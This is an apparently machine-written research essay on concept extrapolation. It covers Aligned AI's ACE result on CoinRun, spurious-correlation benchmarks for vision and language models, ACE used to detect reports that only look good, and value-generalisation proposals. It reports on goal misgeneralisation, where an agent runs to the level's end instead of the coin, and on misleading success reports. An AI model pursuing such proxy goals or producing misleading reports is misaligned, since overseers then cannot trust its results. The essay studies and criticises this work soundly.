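The true ceiling is probably well above 75%, though the evidence is indirect. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, reports that agents with enough training levels and time learn a "near optimal policy" for all levels. That result is for levels with the coin at the far right. A coin in the middle of a level may be harder to reach, for example if the agent jumps past it, but it may also be easier, because the agent does not have to survive the rest of the level.

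The agents that Shah and colleagues trained on varied coin positions can't serve as the ceiling, because their set-up was too different. Such differences affect results a lot. In Plaut's chart, the agent without help seems to have collected more moved coins than the ACE agent did here, even though Plaut describes that agent as ignoring them.

### One run or many

With 50,000 test levels, chance in the choice of levels hardly affects the scores. For the ACE agent, the standard error is

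√(0.717 × 0.283 / 50,000) = 0.002, or 0.2 points

The other scores have about the same uncertainty, so the 12.57-point gap between ACE and the standard agent can't be due to an unlucky set of test levels.

Testing one agent on 50,000 levels does not show how another training run would turn out. Training starts from random network weights and random experience, so two runs of the same method can produce agents that behave differently. ACE adds more variation because it explores only 50 levels and has to find two useful candidate rewards in them. In another run, it might find one reward for the coin and another for something irrelevant, or miss the coin. The paper reports one score per agent and no spread over training runs.

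How much this matters depends on how much the scores vary between runs. If the two methods' scores varied independently, each with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between one run of each would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and a gap of 12.57 points would be very unlikely to arise by chance. If each method's standard deviation were 6 points, the difference would have a standard deviation of 8.5 points, and the gap would be much less convincing.

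There is some reason to expect the game scores to vary between runs. When Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on the original Waterbirds data, the worst-group accuracy of one version varied widely from run to run. Those results come from image classifiers, so they don't show how much the game scores would vary.

More runs would not have taken much computing time. Langosco and colleagues report that each of their training runs took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, so training five new standard agents would take about 150 hours. At the same speed, the extra 100,000 steps would take about a minute. Armstrong and colleagues could therefore have repeated the later stages many times from the same trained agent, unless the ACE analysis was very slow.

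Two other comparisons would have helped. One is to train the agent for 100,000 steps on R₀ instead of R₁. If its score stayed near 59%, that would rule out extra practice on the test levels as part of the reason for the gain. The other is to replace ACE with DivDis or another method that looks for several hypotheses. The paper says that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had applied such methods to reinforcement learning before. Without this second comparison, it is unclear whether the gain depends on ACE or would follow from any reasonable way of producing two candidates.

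### Whether others can repeat it

In 2023, outsiders could not check any of this by running ACE. The paper calls ACE a "proprietary algorithm" and says it uses unlabelled data and diversification, but does not give its loss function or settings.

The 2025 paper by Daniels and colleagues, which shares four authors with the earlier one, gives much more detail. It includes the loss, the learning rates and the weight of the unlabelled data for each dataset, and says that the lower bound on the mix rate starts at zero and rises steadily during training. This is enough for other researchers to implement ACE themselves for images or text with two labels.

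The 2025 paper is not enough to reproduce the game experiment. It contains no game and does not cite the 2023 paper. Anyone trying to repeat the result would have to guess the bound on the mix rate, the network that judged the images and how its output became a reward at each step. They would also have to assume that the 2023 version of ACE used the same loss.

No independent reproduction of the ACE result seems to be available. Shah and colleagues reproduced the original failure before the ACE experiment. Later work on moved coins, by Trinh and colleagues and by Czempin and colleagues, tested agents that ask for help instead. The claim therefore still rests on the company's own scores.

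### Publicity and reception

The paper itself mixes strong and modest claims. It says the experiment shows that the goal generalisation problem is "solveable", and that ACE "could scale to a full solution". But it also calls success in one test environment "a good start" and expresses the hope that the work is only a first step.

Aligned AI's press release is much less restrained. It says the company is the first to "surpass" the CoinRun benchmark, and quotes its chief executive, Rebecca Gorman, calling the result "a seismic shift for countless industries". However, Langosco and colleagues used the moved coin to demonstrate a failure and did not set a passing score. The release also says that ACE "figures out to go for the coin", as a human would, but doesn't mention that a person chose between the two pictures. It gives no scores, so readers could not see that the agent still missed 28%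 of the coins.

The business magazine Fortune did report the scores. In *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, Kahn (2023) gives 59% for the previous best software and 72% for ACE, and sensibly adds that the achievement has yet to hold up in real-world testing. But the 59% is the score of the standard agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained for comparison, and they did not test any rival method. Kahn also describes the baseline as "random actions", although it always moved right. An agent that moved in random directions would probably collect far fewer coins.

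Kahn makes a more important error about how ACE chose its goal, writing that ACE tests which of its two hypotheses better accounts for the new data. ACE can't determine that from levels without rewards, and in the experiment the person supplied the answer.

Armstrong told Kahn that he had seen good progress with half of the 50 levels, and that the company wanted an agent that would find the right goal the first time it met an unfamiliar situation. That would go well beyond the published experiment, in which the agent explored dozens of new levels and retrained before the test. Missing a few coins in the meantime does no harm in a game, but the self-driving car in Kahn's example, which meets a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, has no chance to practice first.

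The press release quotes one outsider, John Sviokla, a co-founder of the advisory firm GAI Insights. He calls the research "a critical step forward" but does not discuss the experiment.

One could also doubt that the result matters much for advanced systems. A system that can do scientific research must be able to notice when two hypotheses fit its data and find a way to distinguish them. If the coin had been moved, it could ask someone what the goal was. A system that can't do this may be too limited to pose much danger, unless people put it in charge of something like weapons. This is a good reason to expect capable systems to notice the ambiguity, but a weaker reason to expect them to act on it. A system could understand that its designers might have wanted the coin and still run to the right if its training reinforced that.

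## What pretrained vision and language models change

A model that has already seen enough pictures of wolves, dogs, tanks and forests could probably pass some tests of concept extrapolation without extrapolating, because the tests would fall within its training data. Armstrong (2026) makes this argument in *Value generalisation Theory of Change* about two classification tasks. In one, the classifier has to tell wolves from huskies, but every wolf in the training photographs stands on snow. In the other, brightness separates pictures of tanks from pictures of empty forests.

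Pretraining means training a network on a large general collection of examples before using it for a particular task. This adds a third set of examples to the labelled source data and the unlabelled target data. The third set may well include wolves on grass and huskies on snow, often with captions that name the animal. The labelled photographs still fit both rules, but these extra examples can help the learner tell the rules apart. The change is partly a matter of degree, since the usual ResNet-50 for Waterbirds was already pretrained on ImageNet, while some newer models have learned from billions of captioned pictures.

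### The tank detector

The tank example comes from an old story that Leask, Armstrong and Gorman call apocryphal in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*. In the version they quote, the Pentagon took 100 photographs of tanks hidden behind trees and 100 of trees alone, and a neural network learned to separate them. Its answers were random on a new set of photographs. Someone eventually noticed that all the original tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days.

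Leask and colleagues built a real dataset with this flaw for Aligned AI, but with tanks on bright days and forests on dark ones. (Armstrong's 2026 post has the tanks on a cloudy day, as in the story.) They trained a version of CLIP, a vision-language model that learns to match pictures with captions, to detect the tanks. The model separated the training pictures perfectly, but it did not clearly separate unlabelled pictures in which the link between tanks and brightness was weaker.

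Aligned AI's algorithm, which Armstrong's post identifies as ACE, used the unlabelled pictures to find a second classifier. A person could choose between the two classifiers by looking at the two pictures on which they disagreed most. Leask and colleagues report that the second classifier then sorted the unlabelled pictures correctly, but they show only 30 of these pictures and give no accuracy figures or dataset sizes.

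The classifier that failed was itself a large pretrained model. The original CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures, which must have included many tanks and forests, but training on the biased labels still produced a brightness detector. Whether Armstrong's prediction holds therefore depends on how someone uses the model. Asking it directly whether a picture contains a tank might work well even if training it on the biased pictures does not.

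### Asking without training

Classifying pictures without any training on the benchmark is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text, or prompt, for each label, such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair". The model converts the picture and the prompts into lists of numbers and picks the prompt that is most similar to the picture:

f(x) = argmax_c sim(φ_I(x), φ_T(t_c))

Here x is the picture, t_c is the prompt for label c, φ_I and φ_T are the networks that process pictures and text, and sim measures similarity. The model is not trained on the benchmark's biased training set, so any reliance on gender or background must come from elsewhere, most likely pretraining.

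Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models in this way. On the CelebA hair-colour task, the best model had a worst-group accuracy of 89.2% without any training on the task, about the same as Group DRO's 88.9%.

Larger models did better on CelebA overall, but they also tended to be trained on more data. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger model did worse in 16 of 26 comparisons. On UrbanCars, which has two spurious cues, worst-group accuracy had almost no correlation with model size (0.05) but a moderate correlation with the amount of training data (0.41). Filtering the data also seems to help. Models trained on one filtered collection averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size.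 Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, but it may also reflect differences in model design.

Other models give written answers to questions about a picture. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked one of these models, Qwen2-VL, whether the person in each CelebA photograph had blond hair. The table gives its accuracy.

| Hair label | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
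| Blond | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| Not blond | 81.7% | 74.8% |

Hosseini and colleagues argue that the remaining gender gap is not very meaningful, since conventionally trained networks do much worse on blond men. But the model's worst-group accuracy is only 74.8%, and the worst group is now non-blond women. Given the group sizes in the CelebA test set, its overall accuracy would be about 80.5%, while a rule that calls nobody blond would get 86.7%. The model would also call about 2,460 non-blond women blond, nearly as many as the 2,480 women labeled blond.

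The model probably separates blond from light brown hair at a different point than CelebA's labellers did. Hosseini and colleagues note that in many of the photographs where the model's prediction differs from the label, the hair colour is unclear even to humans.

The prompt for Waterbirds was more explicit. It listed the seabirds and waterfowl that count as waterbirds and then asked whether the picture contained one.

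| Model | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Landbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94.6% | 81.4% | 64.0% | 96.0% |
| Llama | 94.3% | 79.9% | 39.0% | 70.9% |
| LLaVA | 59.3% | 13.2% | 77.4% | 99.8% |

All three models were more likely to answer "yes" when the background was water. Qwen, for example, misclassified 36.0% of landbirds as waterbirds when the background was water, but only 4.0% when it was land. Its worst-group accuracy of 64.0% is about what ordinary ERM training achieves, and the other two models scored far lower.

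Hosseini and colleagues caution that the models may err because the pasted pictures look artificial. That could lower accuracy in general, but it would not explain why the models are more likely to answer "waterbird" when the background is water, since the birds in all four groups are cut-outs. The models tested are small and openly available, so the strongest systems of 2026 may do much better.

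*StarFT* (2025) found a similar weakness in zero-shot models, whose worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 61.2 points below their average accuracy. Further training on ImageNet with a method designed to reduce reliance on spurious features narrowed the gap to 49.9 points.

### Training a pretrained model further

Some pretrained models do very well on Waterbirds after training on it. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning of DINOv2, an image network pretrained on unlabeled pictures, beat all the earlier robustness methods in the comparison. A network of the same design pretrained on ImageNet did not beat them.

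The background still affects accuracy on a harder task with the same birds. DINOv2 named the species correctly in 91.6% of ordinary photographs but only 68.4% of those with unfamiliar backgrounds.

CLIP also improves with further training. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* lists a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% for one version of CLIP after Automatic Feature Reweighting, which gives more weight to examples that the original network performs poorly on. The paper's own method did almost equally well whether the correlation in the labelled data was 95% or complete. When the correlation was complete, the information that separates bird from background must have come from the pretrained features and a method designed to ignore backgrounds.

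### Features, exposure and prompts

A high score from a pretrained model has at least three possible explanations. The model may have better features, its training data may have included the test pictures or very similar ones, or the prompt may have specified which feature to use.

The DINOv2 result is the best evidence for better features, because the comparison uses the same network design and no prompt. It does not completely rule out exposure, since DINOv2 may have seen more of the same birds during pretraining.

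Better features can still be biased. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of Qwen2-VL's image network, without its language component. The classifiers' performance dropped about as much as the full model's on pictures that lacked a spurious cue.

The data used for further training also matter. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies strong pretrained models trained on a weaker model's labels. In the paper's theory, the strong model improves on its teacher if it gets enough examples and if exceptions to the spurious correlation are equally common in both models' training data. If exceptions are more common in one model's data than in the other's, the improvement can disappear no matter how many examples there are. Experiments on datasets including Waterbirds support this.

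Exposure can mean that the model has seen the test pictures themselves or only many similar ones. Armstrong's remark is about similar ones. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, checks for exposure to the test pictures themselves by comparing the model's accuracy on test pictures that have a near-duplicate in the pretraining data with its accuracy on the rest.

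This check would have little power on CelebA's smallest group. Suppose 18 of the 180 blond men in the test set have near-duplicates, and a model gets all 18 right but only 85% of the others. The duplicates would raise the group's score from 85% to 86.5%, a difference of fewer than three photographs.

Exposure to similar pictures during pretraining is harder to rule out. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) found that accuracy was higher on test pictures that closely resembled something in the pretraining data. This correlation doesn't show that the resemblance raised accuracy, because common subjects may also be easier to recognise. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) suggests that overlap may explain some of CLIP's success on natural photographs, but its search was limited to a public subset of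 CLIP's pretraining data. These studies used other test sets, so it is unclear how much exposure contributes to scores on Waterbirds and CelebA.

One could test for exposure by pasting birds photographed after a model's pretraining onto new backgrounds. If the model is less accurate on these images than on the original Waterbirds images, it probably benefited from seeing the old photographs in pretraining. The test would not remove the benefit of having seen millions of other birds.

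A prompt removes the ambiguity that concept extrapolation is meant to address. Sarridis and colleagues used hair descriptions such as "platinum blonde" and "auburn". If they had written prompts about men and women, the same model would have classified gender. For the HAPPY and SAD faces, one pair of prompts about expressions and another about the printed words could produce both classifiers without any labelled faces. Whoever writes the prompt has already chosen a rule, so a high zero-shot score doesn't show that a model can discover two candidate rules.

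Some methods also need prompts that name the spurious feature. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) lists ten such prompts for Waterbirds, including "A photo of a forest background", as well as prompts for each combination of bird and background. These prompts supply much of the information that Group DRO gets from group labels.

The choice of prompt can change the score considerably. In *SAGE*, the worst-group accuracy of one version of CLIP on CelebA ranged from 68.1% to 77.5% across three ways of choosing prompts. But naming the intended feature does not always stop a model from using a spurious one. Qwen, Llama and LLaVA relied on the background even when given a definition of "waterbird".

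### SpuriVerse: starting from a model's mistakes

Waterbirds and CelebA each test one correlation that people chose in advance. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for correlations that mislead pretrained models in practice. They built their benchmark, SpuriVerse, in five steps:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures from four existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
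2. GPT-4o then judged which of these errors came from a spurious correlation and suggested the feature responsible. This left 1,717 questions, of which human annotators accepted 194.
3. For each question, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the spurious feature and one without it.
4. An image generator made ten pictures from each description, and people checked them.
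5. Yang and colleagues kept a question if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max did at least 30 percentage points worse on the pictures with the feature.

This left 124 correlations. For example, a model may answer that it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella, even though the sun is visible. For each correlation, SpuriVerse contains the original picture and the ten generated ones with the misleading feature, which makes 1,364 questions in total.

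The last step may have let some false cases through. Suppose a feature has no effect and a model is right on 60% of pictures with or without it. If the model is tested on ten pictures with the feature and ten without, its accuracy will be at least 30 points lower on those with the feature about 13% of the time by chance. At least one of three independent models would show such a gap about a third of the time. The human review makes false cases less likely but does not rule them out.

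Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, including several of the leading ones at the time. The table shows five of them, along with their accuracy on ordinary questions from the same source benchmarks.

| Model | Original misleading pictures | Generated misleading pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
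| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original pictures, partly because Yang and colleagues included only questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o's score is therefore low by design, and other models may make similar mistakes. The generated pictures are a somewhat better test because they are new, but every model still did at least 30 points worse on them than on ordinary questions.

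Not all of the errors in SpuriVerse are spurious correlations in the same sense as those in Waterbirds. In some cases, a model takes a mannequin for a real person or a scarf for a stuffed toy, which could be a failure to recognise the object.

Warning a model about spurious features helped more than asking it to reason step by step. With a warning, GPT-4o's accuracy on the original pictures rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, and a smaller Qwen model's rose from 37.9% to 51.6%. Their accuracy on ordinary questions changed by about two points.

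### The cost of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained two models on some of the correlations and tested them on others, so that the models could not succeed by memorising particular features.

| Training examples | Llama, misleading | Llama, ordinary | Qwen, misleading | Qwen, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original misleading pictures | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
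| Generated misleading pictures | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated misleading and ordinary | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

The columns for misleading pictures use the original misleading pictures, and each test set had only about 25. The gains from training on generated pictures are still too large to be mostly chance.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general skill of ignoring shortcuts and using the whole scene. But the models could also have learned to avoid the most obvious answer. That answer is usually wrong in the training examples but usually right on ordinary questions, which would explain why accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 points for Qwen and almost 17 for Llama. Yang and colleagues suggest instead that accuracy fell because the models normally depend on shortcuts for some of their correct answers.

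Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common misleading pictures are. Qwen gained 43.2 points on these and lost 14.0 on ordinary questions. Its overall accuracy would improve only if misleading pictures made up more than a certain share p of all questions:

43.2p = 14.0(1 − p), so p = 24.5%

The 124 confirmed cases are 0.2% of the questions that Yang and colleagues started with. The true share is probably higher, because they searched only GPT-4o's errors and filtered them strictly, but it is unlikely to be near a quarter. Fine-tuning of this kind makes more sense where errors on unusual cases are especially harmful.

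### ACE on language models

ACE can also start from a pretrained model. Daniels and colleagues used ACE to train language models to distinguish good outcomes from reports that only look good. In the labelled examples, the reports are always accurate, so "the outcome is good" and "the report looks good" are completely correlated. In the unlabelled examples, some reports are misleading.

In this task, a good outcome always comes with a good report, so the only possible conflict is a good report of a bad outcome. The intended classifier is therefore the one that answers "no" when the two classifiers disagree. Daniels and colleagues programmed ACE to look only for this kind of disagreement, so nobody had to label a conflicting example, whereas a person must label one for the HAPPY and SAD faces.

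They tested ACE, DivDis and three existing methods on two datasets, with eight runs of each. The score is the probability that a classifier ranks an outcome that is actually good above one that only looks good. On the first dataset, ACE came within 1% of the best method, which scored 0.985 in their runs. On the second, ACE clearly beat the baselines but not the best method, which scored 0.961. DivDis also beat the baselines on both datasets but did worse than ACE, especially on the second.

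The best method used more information than ACE, which treated the several measurements in each report as a single verdict and ignored the reports that came with the unlabelled examples. Daniels and colleagues suggest that ACE could therefore be useful when the individual measurements contain no sign that anything is wrong.

About 10% of the unlabelled examples were false successes, and Daniels and colleagues set ACE's lower bound on the mix rate to 10%, the setting at which the method should work best. But the task was harder than the image benchmarks because the unlabelled examples were also more difficult in general, and two classifiers could disagree about a difficult example even when its report was accurate. The language models had only 350 million and about one billion parameters, so these results don't show whether ACE would work as well on much larger ones.

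## How far the benchmarks resemble ambiguities about values

Suppose a clinic arranges treatments with an AI assistant trained on the records of adult patients. In every record, the clinic did what the patient chose. A twelve-year-old then refuses a vaccination that her mother has agreed to. This is a value-laden ambiguity because rules that gave the same verdict in training now conflict, and the right verdict depends on what people value, not on a further observation. The table compares this case with the test beds.

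| Test bed | Competing rules | Features named in advance | Unlabelled conflicts supplied | Who settles the answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Two: bird, background | Yes | No, but 240 labelled images break the pattern | The labels | Yes |
| CelebA | Two: hair colour, gender | Yes | No, but the labelled images include blond men | The labels | Yes, unless the hair colour is unclear |
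| Waterbirds-CC | Two: bird, background | Yes | Yes, about 600 photographs | A few target labels | Yes |
| HappyFaces | Two: expression, text | Yes | Yes | A person who labels one conflicting image | Yes, once someone states the purpose |
| CoinRun with ACE | Two: coin, right end | Yes | Yes, from 50 levels without rewards | A person who picks one of two pictures | Yes, the coin |
| Child at the clinic | Unknown | No | Only if the clinic has already seen children | Child, parents, doctors and lawmakers | Disputed |

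### Old rules in conflict

For adults, "the patient agrees" and "the person responsible for the decision agrees" are completely correlated, because the patient and the decision-maker are the same person. The girl's refusal breaks this correlation, just as a smiling face marked SAD breaks the one between expression and text. More adult records wouldn't help determine whose agreement matters.

Four rules fit the records: follow the patient, follow the responsible person, treat only if both agree, or treat if either agrees. Nobody wants the "both" or "either" rule in HappyFaces, but people could reasonably defend all four rules in the clinic. For example, they might require both people to agree to cosmetic surgery but let either one agree to emergency care.

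HappyFaces also resembles the clinic example in that the photographs alone don't show whether the expression or the text matters. But the benchmark's designer already knows the answer and only has to state it. The people who built the clinic's assistant may never have thought about children, so they may be unable to say what they intended.

### An answer that may be a new rule

Many people would reject all four rules. They might let a child refuse a treatment if it can wait and she understands what it does, and otherwise let the parent decide. Two children who both refuse, and whose parents both agree to the treatment, could then get different verdicts. None of the four rules can express this policy, because each depends only on who agrees.

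The best response may not be one of the old labels. A nurse might postpone the injection for a day and explain it again, but the records contain only "treat" and "do not treat".

An old concept can also split. On AXRP, Armstrong gave the example of temperature, whose modern successors include a quantity in physics and the feeling of heat or cold studied in neuroscience. People kept both, so a test in which only one counts as the true extension of the old concept would be badly designed.

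Armstrong's main moral example is even harder to fit into a benchmark with a fixed answer key. He thinks the statement that "all men are created equal" leads fairly directly to votes for women, although this contradicts what its writers intended. If they had written the answer key, they would have marked votes for women as a mistake. Waterbirds doesn't have this problem, because nobody expects the people who defined its labels to change their minds about what a waterbird is.

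### Disagreement that facts do not settle

A test could measure how well the girl understands the vaccination. A score of eight out of ten would be useful evidence, but it wouldn't show how high she must score before her refusal should count, so two doctors could agree about her score and still disagree about what to do.

Some disputes about a child's choice are different. If the girl refuses the vaccine only because she wrongly believes that it causes the disease, correcting the mistake may end the conflict.

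Where the disagreement remains, someone still has to choose a policy. Google DeepMind (2020) suggests looking for principles that people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept, and names three approaches:

- An overlapping consensus consists of the moral beliefs that people already share, and human rights are a promising candidate. People who disagree about the vaccination may still agree that a doctor should treat a child whose life is in immediate danger.
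- Behind a veil of ignorance, people choose a rule without knowing their own position. They wouldn't know whether they would be the child, the mother or the doctor.
- Social choice combines many people's preferences, for example by voting.

These approaches could lead to different policies, and choosing among them is itself a value judgement. Even a shared principle can have unclear limits. Armstrong said on AXRP that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and everything else is clear. He said some of the biggest fights are over cases where the line is unclear, such as embryos.

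### How quickly the number of rules grows

For the HAPPY and SAD faces, the training data lack two combinations of features, and four rules fit. With k completely correlated yes-or-no features, 2^k − 2 combinations are missing, so the number of rules that fit the training data is

2^(2^k − 2)

The last two columns of the table count only simpler rules, which use a single feature or join any set of features with "and" or "or".

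| Features | Missing combinations | Rules that fit | Single-feature rules | Single-feature, "and" and "or" rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 64 | 3 | 11 |
| 4 | 14 | 16,384 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 5 | 57 |

Each label for a missing combination halves the list of possible rules. With four features, one label leaves 8,192 rules, and it takes 14 labels to find the intended one. After 13 labels, two rules remain, and they give different answers for the last combination. A learner with no preference among rules therefore can't extrapolate, because the labels only determine the answers for the combinations they cover.

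This is a serious problem for methods that learn two classifiers and then ask one question to choose between them. If such a method picked two of the 16,384 rules at random, the chance that one of them was the intended rule would be 1 in 8,192. The question doesn't help if neither classifier has learned the intended rule. For example, if they have learned the text and a coloured frame instead of the expression, the answer eliminates one wrong classifier and keeps the other.

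Real networks don't pick rules at random. If a learner considers only single features, two well-chosen labels are enough to identify the right one out of four. If it also considers "and" and "or" rules, it needs at least five labels, because four yes-or-no labels can distinguish at most 16 rules. A preference for natural concepts, such as the clusters that Daniels and colleagues hope to find, could also reduce the number of candidate rules.

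But the preference can also remove the right answer. Suppose the clinic's records also show whether the treatment was urgent and whether the patient understood it. Urgency varied among the adults, but all of them understood. The records then cover four of the 16 combinations, so 2^12 = 4,096 rules fit them, one for each way of filling in the 12 missing combinations. One of these rules is "follow the patient if she understands and the treatment can wait, and otherwise follow the responsible person". A learner limited to single features and simple "and" or "or" rules would exclude it. The 4,096 rules include it only because someone recorded whether patients understood, even though every adult did.

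### Ruling out strange rules

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong on AXRP, raised a related objection. If someone has always sought a high bank balance, their behaviour also fits a desire for a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, reaches a certain length, and a low balance after that. The blockchain keeps reaching new lengths, so any value could be about to reverse.

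Armstrong replied that the number of possible extrapolations is always huge and growing, but the number of useful and acceptable ones is not. He would count it against a rule if it is complicated, or if it reverses for no apparent reason when other human values do not. People could also say that they don't want their preferences to behave this way.

These are sensible reasons to ignore the blockchain, but they help less in the clinic. Many people think a patient's refusal should count for more above a certain age, and a sudden change at 16 or 18 somewhat resembles the change in Filan's example. Telling the two apart requires knowing that age is related to maturity and that laws need clear limits, so the learner needs a lot of prior knowledge about human values.

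Armstrong also suggested combining the remaining candidates conservatively, for example by adding the logarithms of their values. The table applies this to the vaccination, with invented scores between 0 and 1.

| Action | Respects the child's wish | Protects her health | Sum of natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inject now | 0.1 | 1.0 | −2.30 |
| Cancel the injection | 1.0 | 0.3 | −1.20 |
| Postpone it and explain again | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.46 |

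Postponing has the highest total score, although neither value alone ranks it first. Combining old values can therefore lead to a choice that none of the old rules would. But someone has to think of postponing and choose the scores.

Conservative combination also fails when the candidates are exact opposites. Filan pointed out that if one candidate favours a high bank balance and the other a low one, they agree on nothing. Armstrong accepted that the method doesn't really work for strictly opposed values, and called it more of a placeholder than a full method.

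### Armstrong's case for starting with pictures

Armstrong told Filan that the company Aligned AI already had a broad plan for extending values, and used pictures as the simplest non-trivial problem on which to try it. Pictures were easier to start with than CoinRun and had possible commercial uses. Armstrong thinks people misunderstand the image benchmarks if they see them as the first step towards aligned AI, because the work went in roughly the opposite order, from the broad plan to the pictures.

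Filan asked whether a powerful AI would present new difficulties that don't arise with pictures. Armstrong answered that success with pictures would never justify using a method on such a system. He said this would take a well-supported theory, which the picture experiments could help to develop. He compared the experiments to the toy examples that have helped physicists and philosophers.

Armstrong also defended the focus on producing candidates. In his example, an AI has learned from videos of happy people, and its goal could be either more such videos or more happy people. He considers most of the problem solved once the AI has both candidates, because a person can choose between them or the system can act conservatively. He said that asking a person is only a stopgap for current systems and will ultimately not work.

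This is a good defence of HappyFaces as an exercise in producing candidates, but the exercise is easy because the two features vary separately in the unlabelled photographs. Unlabelled records of children may show the clinic's assistant that parents and children disagree, but they don't necessarily suggest postponing the injection.

### The 2026 programme on value generalisation

In August 2026, Armstrong set out a research plan for "value generalisation", his newer name for extending values to new situations. He contrasts it with empirical generalisation, in which a system updates its concepts so it can still influence the world effectively.

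Scientists can refine a concept, as they did with heat, or abandon it if it no longer helps, as they did with vitalism, the idea that living things contain a special life force. An AI instructed to avoid human suffering can't abandon the concept of suffering just because it has found a better way to predict what brains do. It has to work out what the concept should cover in its new picture of the world. Armstrong therefore considers value generalisation strictly harder than empirical generalisation. He adds that unlimited observation and computation would be enough for the empirical kind but would leave moral choices open.

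The argument identifies a real difference, but "never discard" is too strong. People have also given up some value concepts, such as the kind of honour that once required a duel. A system that had to preserve every value in its training data might keep that one too. To avoid this, it would need a way to decide which concepts to extend and which to drop, and observation alone doesn't provide one.

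Armstrong divides the research into three parts, none of which the image benchmarks test fully:

| Part of the programme | In the clinic | In HappyFaces |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise that a situation is new in a way that matters for values | Notice that the patient is a child, and ignore that she has an unusual coat | The rules tell entrants that there are conflicting images |
| Establish which features should decide | Consider her understanding, the urgency and her mother's role | People chose expression and text before training began |
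| Reach a good decision, then criticise and improve it | Postpone the injection, get advice and reconsider | A person chooses one of two classifiers, and the score does not include the choice |

HappyFaces comes closest to the second part, because an entrant's algorithm still has to find the two features in the pictures.

Armstrong also claims that progress on value generalisation will help empirical generalisation, but probably not the other way round. The second half fits poorly with his 2022 argument that a good model of the world would make "actual happy people" a fairly easy hypothesis to find. Better empirical knowledge would help the clinic too, for example by showing what most twelve-year-olds understand about vaccines. His stronger point is that a system can know what people would want without having that as its goal. He therefore wants an explicit method that developers can build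 into the system's goals.

If the claim is right, the research will also make AI more capable. Armstrong accepts this and wants to do the work early, while systems are weaker and easier to control. He prefers a company to an academic project because a company can keep dangerous results secret or patent them. An independent ethics board would own the intellectual property and could switch the company to selling safer by-products. He admits the board would have little real power if employees were ready to move to a partner organisation and continue the work there.

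The plan includes few probabilities. Armstrong says the plan rests on a judgement call that these problems belong together and that it makes sense to tackle them as one. The first phase will include setting benchmarks for each step.

### Replies from readers

Some readers of Armstrong's 2026 posts doubted that a special method is necessary. One argued that language models learn their characters from human writing, so their values should extend about as far as human values do. The models would become uncertain in roughly the situations where people would have to stop and think. On this view, models start out partly aligned, and the main danger is that later training damages that alignment.

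Another reader asked whether the plan was simply to collect transcripts of people reasoning about unfamiliar moral problems and train a model on them. Armstrong answered that such transcripts would help with the final decision, but that people don't notice a new kind of situation by reasoning in words. In the clinic example, someone whose transcript begins "the patient is a child, so we must consider her maturity" has already done the first two parts of the work.

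A third reader agreed that better capabilities don't automatically bring better values, but expected Armstrong's research to add little to capabilities. If so, secrecy matters less and the case for a company is weaker. Armstrong still thought the research posed a real risk.

### Whether models already have the concepts

Others also think that models can learn the necessary concepts from human text. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that pretraining on human content plausibly gives models quite human-like representations, and that models need to understand concepts such as honesty and harmlessness very early. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) goes further and claims that people can now convey to a computer both what their words mean and what they actually prefer.

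If this is right, the long list of rules is much less of a problem, because developers would only have to point to the right concept. A model trained on many discussions of children's consent could suggest postponing the injection and identify understanding and urgency as relevant, even if neither varied in the clinic's records.

Choosing among known concepts is enough when someone already has a clear intention, as with HappyFaces, but not when people disagree or haven't decided what they want. For example, even if a model perfectly described five policies on children's consent, the clinic would still have to choose one.

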